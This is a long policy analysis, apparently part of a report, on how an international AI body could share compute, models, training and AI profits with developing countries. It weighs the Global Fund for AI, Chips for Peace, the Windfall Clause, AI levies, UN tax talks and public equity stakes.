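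A regional centre can't close the gap with the frontier AI states. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the European Union's share of the world's AI compute at about 5 per cent. The United States and China together hold about 90 per cent, leaving roughly 5 per cent for everyone else. The realistic aim is enough compute to adapt existing models and keep public services running.

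Public compute programmes exist in the United States, Europe and Japan, but they mostly serve researchers in rich countries. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends new or expanded facilities with an explicit duty to serve developing countries. Development banks and donors would share the cost, and independent reviewers would check who gets access. T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks that advises the G20 group of large economies, proposed that the G20 agree on norms for governing AI compute worldwide. The G20 has the advantage of including both frontier AI states, but most of the countries that would need a regional centre are not members.

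If a foreign cloud provider cuts a country off, a regional computing centre can keep the country's tax office and hospitals running. This protection is temporary, because the centre needs replacement chips every few years and foreign governments can block their export.

### Cheaper access to models

In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues calculated was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Moderate use of a leading model through an API, which lets other software send it requests, cost about $18 a month, or roughly 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. AI prices keep falling, but at these levels a single world price excludes many people.

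Developers could charge less in poorer countries, as film-streaming and software companies do. Those companies profit from it because each extra customer costs them very little. An AI developer pays for computing each time a customer asks a question, so it may lose money on every cheap subscription. People in rich countries can also buy at the lower price by using a virtual private network, which hides their location. The developer sets the discount and can withdraw it at any time.

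A donor could pay the difference instead. If it paid $15 of a $20 monthly subscription, a million subscribers would cost it $180 million a year. At that rate, $3 billion would cover about 17 million people for one year, or 1.4 per cent of the population of the least developed countries. Most of these subscribers would probably be city dwellers with good internet connections. A study that Dennis and colleagues cite found that 47 per cent of urban residents in Sub-Saharan Africa had internet access, compared with 12 per cent of rural residents.

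Subsidising particular applications makes more sense. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN's scientific panel on AI found in November 2026 that applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture had already brought documented benefits. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, recommends that Washington support such applications to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute and to make the United States their preferred AI partner. But spending has been small so far. The US export credit agency approved less than $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI.

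### Open models

A government can adapt an open model and keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt. India's national AI programme uses open models to build its own applications. The main costs are compute and the engineers who run the system.

An international body can pay to adapt public models, host them in a regional centre and test them in local languages, though it can't order a company to publish its models. A centre running open models is the best technical protection against a sudden cut-off, since neither the developer nor a foreign cloud company can switch the centre off. But developers may stop publishing their best models. A country relying on the centre would keep its existing version, which might fall behind what its competitors use.

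### Training and local evaluation

Training people doesn't require scarce chips, so it is the easiest form of technology sharing to agree on. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network.

Good evidence that training works is harder to find. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) states that over 87 per cent of the graduates of a German course for policymakers implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. The course may not be the reason, because a government that sends officials on such a course has probably already decided to write a strategy. A strategy also does not guarantee that anyone will use AI well.

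Trained people may also leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only one fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. A training programme therefore needs local jobs or research grants alongside it, unless it trains people such as nurses and civil servants, who are less likely to move abroad to work in AI. A course can help a call-centre worker in Manila get another job, but the Philippines recovers its foreign earnings only if the new employer also sells abroad.

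Local evaluation means testing an AI system in the languages and conditions in which people will use it. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) cites a Gates Foundation report that found the best speech-recognition systems have error rates below 6 per cent in English but above 60 per cent in Yoruba, a language of West Africa. A Nigerian clinic that relied on the English result could make dangerous mistakes.

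Evaluation matters for security too. The UN Innovation Network reports that the safety protections of AI systems are easier to get around in some languages with little training data. A criminal anywhere can use such a language, so a test by Yoruba speakers in Ibadan also protects people in London. Even a security-only body would have good reason to pay for these tests.

### What the proposed Global Fund for AI could buy

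Secretary-General Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI, also called the Global Fund for AI Capacity Development, to pay for basic skills, data and compute. His July 2025 report suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion over two to four years. In a speech that the United Nations published in February 2026, he set the target at $3 billion.

The report sorts countries into five tiers by AI maturity, from tier 0 ("AI nascent") to tier 4 (developers of advanced models). The Fund would concentrate on tier 0, and on tier 1 where appropriate, because private investment is least likely there. Donors, UN agencies and recipients would sit on a steering committee, and independent experts would assess the projects. The Fund could pay in stages as countries reached agreed milestones, following the example of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

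The sums are small per person or per country. The populations below are rounded, and 92 is the UN's count of least developed, landlocked developing and small island developing states.

| How to divide $3 billion | Share |
|---|---|
| Among about 6.8 billion people in developing countries | $0.44 a person |
| Among about 1.2 billion people in the least developed countries | $2.50 a person |
| Equally among 92 vulnerable states | $33 million a state |

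According to the UN report, a basic package would be of similar size in most countries, which suggests giving each country an equal share. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would then get more than $3,000 a person, and Ethiopia about 25 cents. Equal shares are defensible for fixed costs, such as a small team of experts who advise the government, but not for training, which costs more as the number of students rises.

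The amount of compute the money can buy depends on the rental price of AI chips, which varies by chip model and contract length. At an assumed late-2026 price of $3 an hour for a high-end chip, the whole $3 billion would rent about 38,000 chips for three years. At $2 an hour it would rent about 57,000, and at $5 about 23,000.

The Fund also has to pay for skills, data and advice, so suppose it spends a quarter of its money on compute. At $3 per chip per hour, each of the 92 states would get about 100 chips for three years, worth roughly $8 million. A university could use them to adapt open models, and a few ministries could run services on them. They would be far too few to support a frontier developer. Dennis and colleagues cite a projection that the compute for one leading training run may cost as much as $1 billion by 2027. The United Arab Emirates alone has put about $148 billion into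 AI since 2024, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which is nearly 50 times the Fund's target.

Raising even $3 billion will be difficult. *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI* (Berker, 2026) reports that in July Guterres was still asking governments to support the Fund and promised detailed recommendations soon. In September, *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (dpa-AFX, 2026) still listed the Fund among the things he had called for, and neither article names a pledge.

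The AIDS fund asked for $18 billion in its latest round, but nine of its ten leading donors reduced their support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Donor Nation Cuts to Global Health Financing Affect Millions* (2026). allAfrica's *Global Fund Board Welcomes Final Eighth Replenishment Outcome of U.S.$12.64 Billion* reports the final total, which was 70 per cent of the goal. If the AI fund raised the same share of its goal, it would receive $2.1 billion. That will probably be harder for the AI fund, because the AIDS fund has existed since 2002 and has saved an estimated 70 million lives.

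The United Nations also suggests that technology companies donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $750 million a year would require annual transactions of $1.5 trillion at the higher rate or $7.5 trillion at the lower one. The UN's precedent, an airline ticket charge that supports the health agency Unitaid, has raised just over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year.

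The Fund sorts countries into tiers by their AI capacity, not their losses, which is the larger problem for a drafter concerned with deployment harms. The Philippines isn't one of the 92 vulnerable states, and its large service industry probably puts it above the lowest tiers, so it could lose much of its call-centre income and still get almost nothing from the grants. For countries in the middle tiers, the UN proposes only coordination among funders and donated services. The Fund is a reasonable way to help countries start using AI, but supporters shouldn't present it as compensation.

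### Making access conditional on safety

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes combining technology sharing with safety rules. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to promote civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would make three commitments.

Member countries would regulate the most capable AI systems within their borders, using common standards aimed at catastrophic risks. Those that gain most from AI would share its benefits, for instance through subsidised models, computing capacity or cash. All members would also work together to keep dangerous systems away from states outside the agreement, partly through export controls.

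Each commitment supports the others. Benefits compensate members for the burden of regulation, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. An international organisation would write the standards, and governments would put them into national law. Experts from the organisation, or other members, would then check compliance. A member that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to advanced chips and AI software.

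This threat works only while the member would lose more than it would gain by breaking the rules. Suppose a country receives $10 million worth of compute at the start of each year for five years, and could gain $25 million by breaking the rules once. After the second delivery it still expects another $30 million worth, so it complies. After the third it expects only $20 million worth and does better by breaking the rules. If it had received all the chips in the first year, the threat would never have worked. A drafter should therefore prefer renewable benefits to a programme with a fixed end, and cloud access to a single shipment of chips.

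The form of the benefit matters as much as the timing, because a developer can close an API account within minutes but nobody can take back a downloaded model or what an engineer has learned. O'Keefe warns that a country might leave the agreement and keep shared chips or model weights, and concludes that benefits have to help recipients without making it easy for them to defect. Training and open models are therefore best given without conditions, while cloud credits and access to the newest closed models can come with conditions.

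The threat to withhold technology also depends on what other suppliers offer. If the package is worth $10 million a year and compliance costs $4 million, the country gains $6 million. It will refuse the package if China offers technology worth $7 million without safety conditions. O'Keefe expected such competition, and the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization could increase it. Anyone can already download capable open models without signing a treaty. Conditional access will therefore work best for scarce goods, such as the newest chips, or in an agreement that includes both the United States and China.

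O'Keefe proposed an American-led group of allies and left open whether countries that aren't democracies could join. The plan also leaves unsettled how inspectors would check the use of AI chips at an acceptable cost and who would fund the organisation, among other details. Governments might also be reluctant to apply the rules to their own secret AI programmes. The proposal explains well how benefits can support safety rules, but it doesn't yet include a way to deal with a powerful member that breaks them, because expelling the United States would remove the main supplier.

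### Spreading dangerous capabilities

Shared compute, like a shared model, could help a terrorist design a toxin. Researchers have found that civilian nuclear aid was associated with weapons programmes. Dennis and colleagues add that more developers at the frontier could increase the pressure to skip safety tests, and warn that the harm from sharing could outweigh all its benefits.

The reply depends on what is shared and how much. The $8 million of compute per country in the example above is less than 1 per cent of the projected cost of a leading training run. But if 20 countries combined their shares, they would have about $160 million of compute, roughly twice the estimated compute cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. A centre of that size should check what its largest users are training. Cloud companies can classify computing jobs without reading all the data, and future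 chips might enforce some limits themselves, though this needs much more research.

Even small amounts of compute can be misused, because adapting an existing model for a cyberattack takes far less compute than training a new one. For the most capable models, access through an API is safer than publishing the weights, since the developer can refuse dangerous requests and block abusive users. Training nurses or testing a crop-disease application adds almost no risk of misuse. The objection therefore applies strongly to giving away the newest models but only weakly to most of what the Global Fund for AI would buy.

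### When conditions become coercion

A supplier can also withdraw access for purposes unrelated to safety. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A frontier AI state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could share generously, wait until hospitals and ministries relied on its systems, and then threaten to switch them off.

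Some conditions on access to technology already mix safety with foreign policy. The United Arab Emirates obtained American chips by accepting US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. A rule against passing chips to unauthorised users is easy to defend on security grounds, but a general limit on working with China also serves American strategy. A poorer country would have less power to negotiate over such a limit.

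The terms can also change quickly. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a US rule that split the world into three groups with different access to advanced chips. The Biden administration published the rule in its last days in office, and the Trump administration signalled that it would repeal it before it was due to take effect in May 2025. Other governments had to plan around the rule without having a vote on it.

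Defenders of conditions can reply that every treaty attaches duties to benefits and that countries are free to decline. This reply is fair when the benefit really adds to what the country could have bought anyway, but not when the supplier's own export controls created the shortage.

A better reply is to limit the supplier's discretion. The mandate can list the conditions a supplier may set, all of them about safety, and let an independent panel decide whether a country has broken them. It can also require several months' notice before a suspension and exempt hospitals and other essential services. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) calls on the G7 group of rich democracies to establish enforceable guarantees of lasting access to compute, data, models and platforms.

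A promise to share computing power is hard to enforce, since no international court can make the United States ship chips. A supplier could make its promise more believable by paying in advance for compute in a third country, so that the compute would keep running even if the supplier changed its mind. The supplier has to give up some control for recipients to trust its promise, but this would weaken its leverage over a country that broke the safety rules, so the third country would need to follow the panel's decisions rather than the supplier's.

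### Dependence on the companies that give

McNeil applies the warning about relying on the dominant technology companies to the Global Fund for AI, which may accept compute, models and training from them. Even a data centre owned by a local company may use NVIDIA's chips, Amazon's cloud software and OpenAI's models. McNeil argues that the UN treats two different goals, spreading AI quickly and reducing the power of a few companies, as if they were one.

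The UN's own plan supports part of this criticism. It suggests that companies offer discounted services in return for "access to emerging markets and talent pools". A company that donates $10 million in cloud credits may recover the money later, because a ministry that has built its systems around one provider will find it expensive to switch.

One reply is that refusing the aid wouldn't make anyone independent. A country with no AI engineers has little power to bargain with OpenAI or to judge alternatives, while one that has trained its people on foreign systems can at least switch later. This argument is weaker for free cloud services, which may teach officials little more than how to use one company's product.

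The Fund could reduce the problem with purchasing rules that favor cash over credits and require every project to show that it can move to another provider. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* similarly recommends open standards, portable computing jobs and contractual safeguards. These rules would deter some donors, and a fund with no pledges may feel unable to refuse anyone.

Taylor and Tan's *AI Multilateralism* proposes a more ambitious solution, in which a small group of middle powers would jointly own and govern compute, data and models. It cites a working cross-border prototype and sets out a 36-month plan. Joint ownership would let members control prices and access, although they would still have to buy most of their chips from NVIDIA. It would also cost far more than $33 million a country, so the poorest states could probably join only if richer members paid their share.

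## Sharing money through profit pledges, taxes and ownership stakes

Money is more useful than chips or training to a country that has lost export income, because it can pay for imports straight away. The ways Dennis and colleagues list to share AI's financial proceeds include cash transfers, equity in AI companies and a global development fund. Equity is a source of money and a cash transfer is a way of spending it, so a drafter has to decide both how to raise the money and how to spend it, and can combine almost any source with any recipient.

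| Source | Legal act that creates it | Who can refuse | When money arrives | How the sum moves with AI's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | A contract the company signs | Any company | Only once its profits are enormous | Zero at first, then a steep rise |
| Levy on AI | A tax law in each country, plus an agreement to pass the money on | Any legislature, above all the US Congress | Within a year or two of the laws | With revenue, chip sales or profits, whichever the law taxes |
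| Public fund holding shares | A purchase, a gift, or a law that makes companies issue shares | Governments, and companies too if it is a gift | When companies pay dividends or the fund sells shares | With dividends and share prices |
| Larger aid budgets | A budget vote in each donor country | Every donor's parliament, every year | Within about a year | Hardly at all |

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. A company gives up little by signing while it doesn't know whether it will ever earn such profits, but once it earns them, it has a lot to lose and will probably refuse.

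Each year the company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world economic output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent of output, and 50 per cent of profits above that. The rates work like income tax brackets, so the company would keep at least half of each extra dollar. Payments at the 1 per cent rate would raise little money, but they would show whether the company keeps its promise before the large payments begin.

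Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) uses IMF forecasts to put world output in 2026 at about $128 trillion. The 1 per cent rate therefore starts at profits of $128 billion, the 20 per cent rate at $1.28 trillion and the 50 per cent rate at $12.8 trillion.

| Annual profit | Owed at 1 per cent | Owed at 20 per cent | Total payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0% |
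| $500 billion | $3.7 billion | $0 | $3.7 billion | 0.7% |
| $2 trillion | $11.5 billion | $144 billion | $155.5 billion | 7.8% |

The best-known AI developers would owe nothing today. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but a loss of $567 million in the third, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

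So far the big profits have gone to a supplier, the chip designer Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports net income of $65.3 billion for the three months to 25 October. At that rate Nvidia would earn $261 billion a year and owe about $1.3 billion under the clause. The company might argue that the clause is meant only for companies that build AI systems. A drafter who wants to include chip designers and cloud companies should name them.

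Three details of the wording can change the payment more than the choice of rates does.

The measure of world output matters most. The $128 trillion figure comes from converting each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. Economists also use purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in April, put world output for the year at $126 trillion at market exchange rates and $223 trillion at purchasing power parity. With the larger figure, the 20 per cent rate would start at $2.23 trillion, and a company earning $2 trillion would pay $17.8 billion instead of $155.5 billion.

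What a company owes under a profit pledge also depends on how the pledge defines profit. In the quarter when Anthropic had its $974 million operating profit, it reported a net loss of $66.3 billion. Most of its net loss for the year so far came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar liabilities. A clause based on net income might have excused the company from paying in a year when its business was doing well.

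The brackets also apply to each company separately. One company earning $2 trillion would pay $155.5 billion, while four companies earning $500 billion each would pay $14.9 billion in total. This makes sense if the worry is one company's dominance, but less sense as a way to fund poorer countries, which lose the same export income however many companies share the profits.

### Whether a company would keep its pledge

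American company directors must act in their company's interest, so shareholders might sue over a promise to give away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts give directors wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. They compare such a promise to share options. In 2005, Facebook, then a small company, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him over $5.3 billion. This was reasonable pay at the time because the options might have become worthless.

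The argument depends on the pledge being cheap when the company signs. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. They estimated that its pledge would have an expected cost of about $649 million in present value, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donation of 2015. Their stated assumptions give a figure of about $1 billion, which a large company could still afford.

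The same case is harder to make in 2026. Nvidia has already passed the first threshold, and investors in AI developers are paying for a real chance of huge profits. The longer companies wait, the more a pledge costs and the stronger a shareholder's objection becomes. The law outside the United States is also less clear. *England & Wales & Windfalls* is part of a project, shelved in 2023, that set out to examine the clause in seven common law jurisdictions.

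OpenAI offers the closest real precedent for a profit pledge. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. It replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. No investor had yet reached the limit. The non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company, which may turn out to be worth more than the original promise, but humanity in general, the intended beneficiary, had no vote on the exchange.

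An international body could make a pledge harder to undo by being the other party to the contract. Its mandate would have to let it accept pledges, inspect companies' accounts and sue a company that doesn't pay. Even then, the company could move profits to a subsidiary that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that careful drafting can reduce such evasion but not eliminate it.

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the clause would mainly empower company managers. Profits that would have gone to many shareholders would become a huge charitable budget, and managers who expected to influence how it was spent might race harder to win it. This objection is strong if the company runs its own foundation, but much weaker if an independent body receives the money and managers have no say in spending it.

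Critics also worry that the clause would discourage investment. A project that earns 20 per cent before the clause would earn 16 per cent in the 20 per cent bracket and 10 per cent in the top one. The top rate starts at a tenth of world output, so 16 per cent is the relevant figure for now, and few companies would abandon a project over that difference. But a rival that hadn't signed would have more money to reinvest, which is a reason to get the leading companies to sign together.

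O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall. They prefer to start with a pledge because it needs only a few companies to agree, not a political majority, and because the money can go to other countries, whereas governments usually spend taxes at home.

### Levies on revenue and computing power

A levy on revenue can raise money long before AI developers make a profit. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue a company earns when people use its models. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue stayed at that level, a 3 per cent levy would raise $3.2 billion a year, slightly more than the UN's target for its proposed Global Fund for AI.

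A levy on compute would be easier to collect because few companies sell the chips. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, and at that rate a 1 per cent levy would raise about $4.3 billion a year. The same levy would apply to a university studying proteins and a company replacing call-centre workers, unless the law exempted some users. Revenue would drop quickly if companies stopped building data centres, even if their existing systems kept displacing workers.

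Other recent proposals would share the gains within one country. Senator Bernie Sanders called in October 2025 for a "robot tax" on large corporations that replace workers, and OpenAI proposed in April 2026 that the United States create a public wealth fund for its own citizens. Amodei likewise spoke of the money going to "the government". An international levy would therefore require the US Congress both to tax some of the country's most valuable companies and to send the proceeds abroad, and the second seems much less likely.

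Other countries could impose a levy on AI services sold to their residents. Suppose a Kenyan hospital owes an American developer $100,000 and Kenya charges 10 per cent. The hospital sends $10,000 to the Kenyan treasury and $90,000 to the developer. Kenya doesn't need American permission unless a tax treaty between the two countries forbids the levy. However, the developer may raise its price until the hospital bears most of the cost.

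The American government may also retaliate. Canada cancelled its 3 per cent tax on digital services in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. If Canada couldn't withstand that pressure, a smaller economy acting alone probably couldn't either. This is a strong reason for countries to adopt such levies together.

### The OECD plan and the UN tax talks

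The most ambitious attempt to move taxing rights between countries came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In 2021 more than 135 governments agreed to its two-part plan. One part set a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinational companies. The other would let a country tax some of the profits of a company that has customers there, even if the company has no office there.

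This profit reallocation would apply to companies with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10 per cent of revenue. The countries where their customers are could tax 25 per cent of the profits beyond that 10 per cent. Using Nvidia's latest net income as a rough guide, about $13 billion of its profit per quarter would be covered, yielding $2.7 billion at a tax rate of 20 per cent. OpenAI would be exempt because it makes losses.

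The plan failed at ratification. To take effect, the treaty needed countries holding at least 600 of 999 points. The negotiators had assigned these points according to how many of the affected companies each country hosted. The United States had 486, so the other countries, with 513, could not bring the treaty into effect without it. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States. The minimum tax survives, but IPS Journal's *It’s time to settle up* notes that the Trump administration obtained an exemption for major American technology companies.

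An AI treaty could face the same problem. If whether it takes effect depends on host countries' shares of the industry, the United States can veto it. Otherwise, it could take effect without covering most of the companies it is meant to tax.

The United Nations is now attempting the second kind of agreement. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes a framework convention with two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones, and one on tax disputes. The African Group began the process in 2022 because its members felt the OECD neglected their interests. Eight countries voted against the terms of reference, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China.

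The United States left the UN tax convention talks in February 2025 and has said it will oppose their results. Tove Maria Ryding of the campaign network Eurodad welcomes its absence, and argues in *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations* that American companies will have to follow other countries' rules if they want to do business there. That is legally correct, but Canada's experience suggests that a company's home government can still get those rules changed.

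*Global Tax Reform Talks At UN* (Shukla, 2026) reports that delegates first discussed drafts of all three texts in August 2026. The sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November and runs until 10 December. Three more sessions will follow in 2027, and the General Assembly is due to receive the final texts in September 2027.

Countries still disagree about the article on dividing taxing rights. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a campaign group's running account of the talks, records that Kenya presented a new version in Nairobi on behalf of the African Group. Indonesia wants the text to recognise economic activity without a physical presence, which would cover most AI services. Pakistan complained that the revised text grants no right to tax at all and asked for another protocol on the digital economy. On a separate article about taxing the very rich, Sierra Leone objected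 that the draft ensures only "effective discussion about taxation" and asked to replace "explore" with "adopt, develop and implement". Drafters of an economic clause for an AI body should likewise check whether its verbs commit states to act.

Several developing countries in the talks want fossil-fuel producers to pay for climate damage, but negotiators have softened the proposals that explicitly linked those companies' profits to compensation, according to National Herald's *Fossil fuel firms may face global climate tax under proposed UN framework*. A special levy on AI companies would probably meet at least as much resistance, because the evidence for harms from AI deployment is far weaker than the evidence for climate damage.

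The UN tax talks have not collapsed, so it still makes sense to leave tax rules out of an AI body's mandate, at least until September 2027. But an agreement would help some countries much more than others. The new taxing rights would depend on where customers are, so a country where few people pay for AI would have little to tax.

When an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with a system from an American developer, both the buyer and the seller are in the United States, so a tax on sales to Philippine customers would not cover the transaction.

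### Shares in AI companies

A public fund that owned shares in many companies could capture some of the bank's savings, because the savings would raise the bank's profits. It would also work without predicting who will gain most from AI. In 2026 the chip designer earned far more than the model developers, and in ten years the winners may be banks or drug companies.

The fund could get shares by buying them, by accepting gifts, or through a law that makes companies issue them. Buying 5 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion costs $50 billion, nearly 17 times the Global Fund's target. Shares issued under such a law would cost the fund nothing but would take value from existing shareholders, who would probably challenge the law in court. Governments can also bargain for shares. In August 2025 the United States took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, largely in return for grants it had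 already promised. An international fund has no such grants to offer. The United States might also cite security grounds to block the fund from holding a large stake if foreign governments were among its owners.

Shareholders receive money when a company pays dividends, which are cash payments from its profits. The board decides whether to pay them, and fast-growing companies often pay none for years because they reinvest all their profits. A fund that needs money sooner can sell some shares each year. Norway's oil fund owns shares in thousands of foreign companies, and the government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year. By that rule, a $50 billion holding would provide $1.5 billion a year.

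A fund's percentage can also shrink when the company issues new shares, which is called dilution. If the fund holds 50 of a company's 1,000 shares, it owns 5 per cent. If the company then sells 250 new shares to other investors, the fund owns 4 per cent. Dilution does no harm if the new investors pay a fair price and the company uses their money well, since 4 per cent of a larger company may be worth more than 5 per cent of a smaller one. It harms the fund if the company sells shares cheaply to favoured investors. AI developers are likely to issue many more shares because computing costs so much. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion to future spending, against revenue of $17 billion in its latest quarter. The fund could ask for the right to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage, but it would need cash to use that right.

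The next table compares what the three AI-specific sources would raise each year from one company. It assumes a 3 per cent levy on revenue and a fund that owns 5 per cent of the company, which pays out 30 per cent of its profits as dividends. In the profitable cases, revenue is twice the profit.

| The company's year | Windfall Clause | Revenue levy | Dividends to the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss, on revenue of $40 billion | $0 | $1.2 billion | $0 |
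| Profit of $100 billion | $0 | $6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Profit of $500 billion | $3.7 billion | $30 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Profit of $2 trillion | $155.5 billion | $120 billion | $30 billion |

Under these assumptions, the levy raises more than the clause until profits reach about $1.75 trillion. The clause works best as insurance against an extreme concentration of wealth, and it would not help a country that lost its call centres this year.

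Share ownership also works partly as insurance. Shares in the companies that benefit from AI will probably rise if it displaces many workers. If AI disappoints, the shares may fall, but fewer workers will need help. A middle-income country could get this protection without a treaty by having its pension funds and central bank buy foreign shares. The poorest countries don't have the savings to do this, which is the best argument for an international fund.

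### A regulator with a stake in the companies

If the body that inspects AI companies also owns shares in them, strict safety decisions cost it money. Suppose it holds 5 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion and its inspectors find a flaw serious enough to take the company's best model off the market. If the share price falls by 20 per cent, its stake loses $10 billion in value.

Governments already face a conflict between earning revenue and protecting national security. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 per cent of the revenue. The US government therefore earns more when it allows these exports, even though it also decides whether they endanger national security.

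Holding shares in every AI company would stop the body from favouring one over another, but strict rules might lower the value of all its shares. Giving up its voting rights would keep the body out of the companies' management but wouldn't remove its financial interest. The body would also need to prevent insider trading, since its inspectors would know about dangerous flaws before other investors.

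The best solution is for a separate organisation to own the shares, with its own board and no access to inspection reports. The safety body's budget should come from fixed contributions that don't vary with the fund. The same governments may still sit on both boards, however. A levy creates a milder conflict of interest than owning shares. The Windfall Clause creates almost none while profits are small, but it would create a severe one if a company ever owed $155 billion.

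### What the 0.7 per cent target suggests about promises

Rich countries could pay for all of this from their aid budgets, without a new treaty or any company's consent. In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on them to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid by the middle of that decade, but as a group they have never reached that target. In 2024 they gave about $212 billion, or 0.33 per cent, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the target. At 0.7 per cent, the total would have been about $450 billion.

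Britain went further than most donors in 2015 by writing into law the target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on aid. If the government misses the target, the law only requires a minister to explain why to Parliament. The government cut aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021 and has since announced a cut to 0.3 per cent by 2027 to pay for defence. So even a legal duty gave recipients little protection once the donor's priorities changed.

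The 0.7 per cent aid target has a better record than it appears to. It may have raised aid in the countries that took it seriously, and the $212 billion in aid is about 70 times what the UN hopes to raise for AI. The United States never accepted the target, so it didn't break a promise by missing it. Still, a target with no penalty or source of money attached depends on each year's politics. A levy with a fixed share set aside for other countries would be safer, though legislatures can repeal levies too.

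Aid also grows only slightly when AI makes donor countries richer. If AI raised their national income by 1 per cent and they kept giving the same share, aid would grow by about $2 billion. And donors can relabel existing aid. A government that moves $100 million from malaria to AI training can announce a new AI programme while giving poorer countries nothing extra. A mandate that relies on aid should therefore state a baseline year and count only aid above that year's level.

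### Governments, households or projects

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should distribute the money from the clause. They want the distributor to be effective, accountable and legitimate, and to consider developers' interests so that companies will sign. The last aim can conflict with the others, since a developer may prefer projects that use its own products.

Governments are the natural recipients if the aim is to replace lost tax revenue. They can keep teachers employed or build power lines, which individual households can't do. But a government may spend the money on its supporters, or cut its own spending on the poor by the same amount. Published accounts and outside audits help reduce these risks, though strict conditions would again let donors use aid as leverage.

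Paying households directly avoids some of this. In an experiment in rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households. Economists Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues estimated that each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50, with very little inflation. Such payments would also bring in foreign currency. When a fund sends dollars and people spend pesos or shillings, the country's banks keep the dollars and can sell them to importers.

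How much each person would receive depends heavily on who qualifies. Dennis and colleagues put the number of people in extreme poverty at nearly 700 million. A $155.5 billion payment would give each of them about $220 a year, while $3.7 billion would give them about $5 each, which isn't worth the cost of delivery. Shared among everyone on Earth, even the larger sum would come to only about $19 each.

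A universal payment fits the claim that people whose work went into AI deserve a share of its profits, a claim *Democratising AI* (2023) also supports. Almost nobody can prove how much their writing contributed to a model, so an equal payment to everyone may be the most practical way to settle that claim. But it is a poor way to help people who have lost their jobs, because most of the money goes to people who haven't.

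Household payments can be politically hard to end, but governments can still cut them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and voters strongly defend it, yet in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it to reduce a budget deficit. People in Malawi would have even less power over an international fund, because they couldn't vote out whoever cut their payments.

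Spending on projects is easier to audit than payments to governments or households, and it suits goods that many people share, such as a testing centre for local languages. But projects are slow, and the funding tends to go to people who write good applications. Projects are probably the best choice for small sums, such as those a revenue levy might raise in its first years. If the sums grew to tens of billions of dollars a year, there would not be enough good projects to absorb them, and most of the money would have to go to governments or households. The mandate could set the threshold for that change before anyone knows which countries will gain from it.

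## Compensating countries and workers for losses

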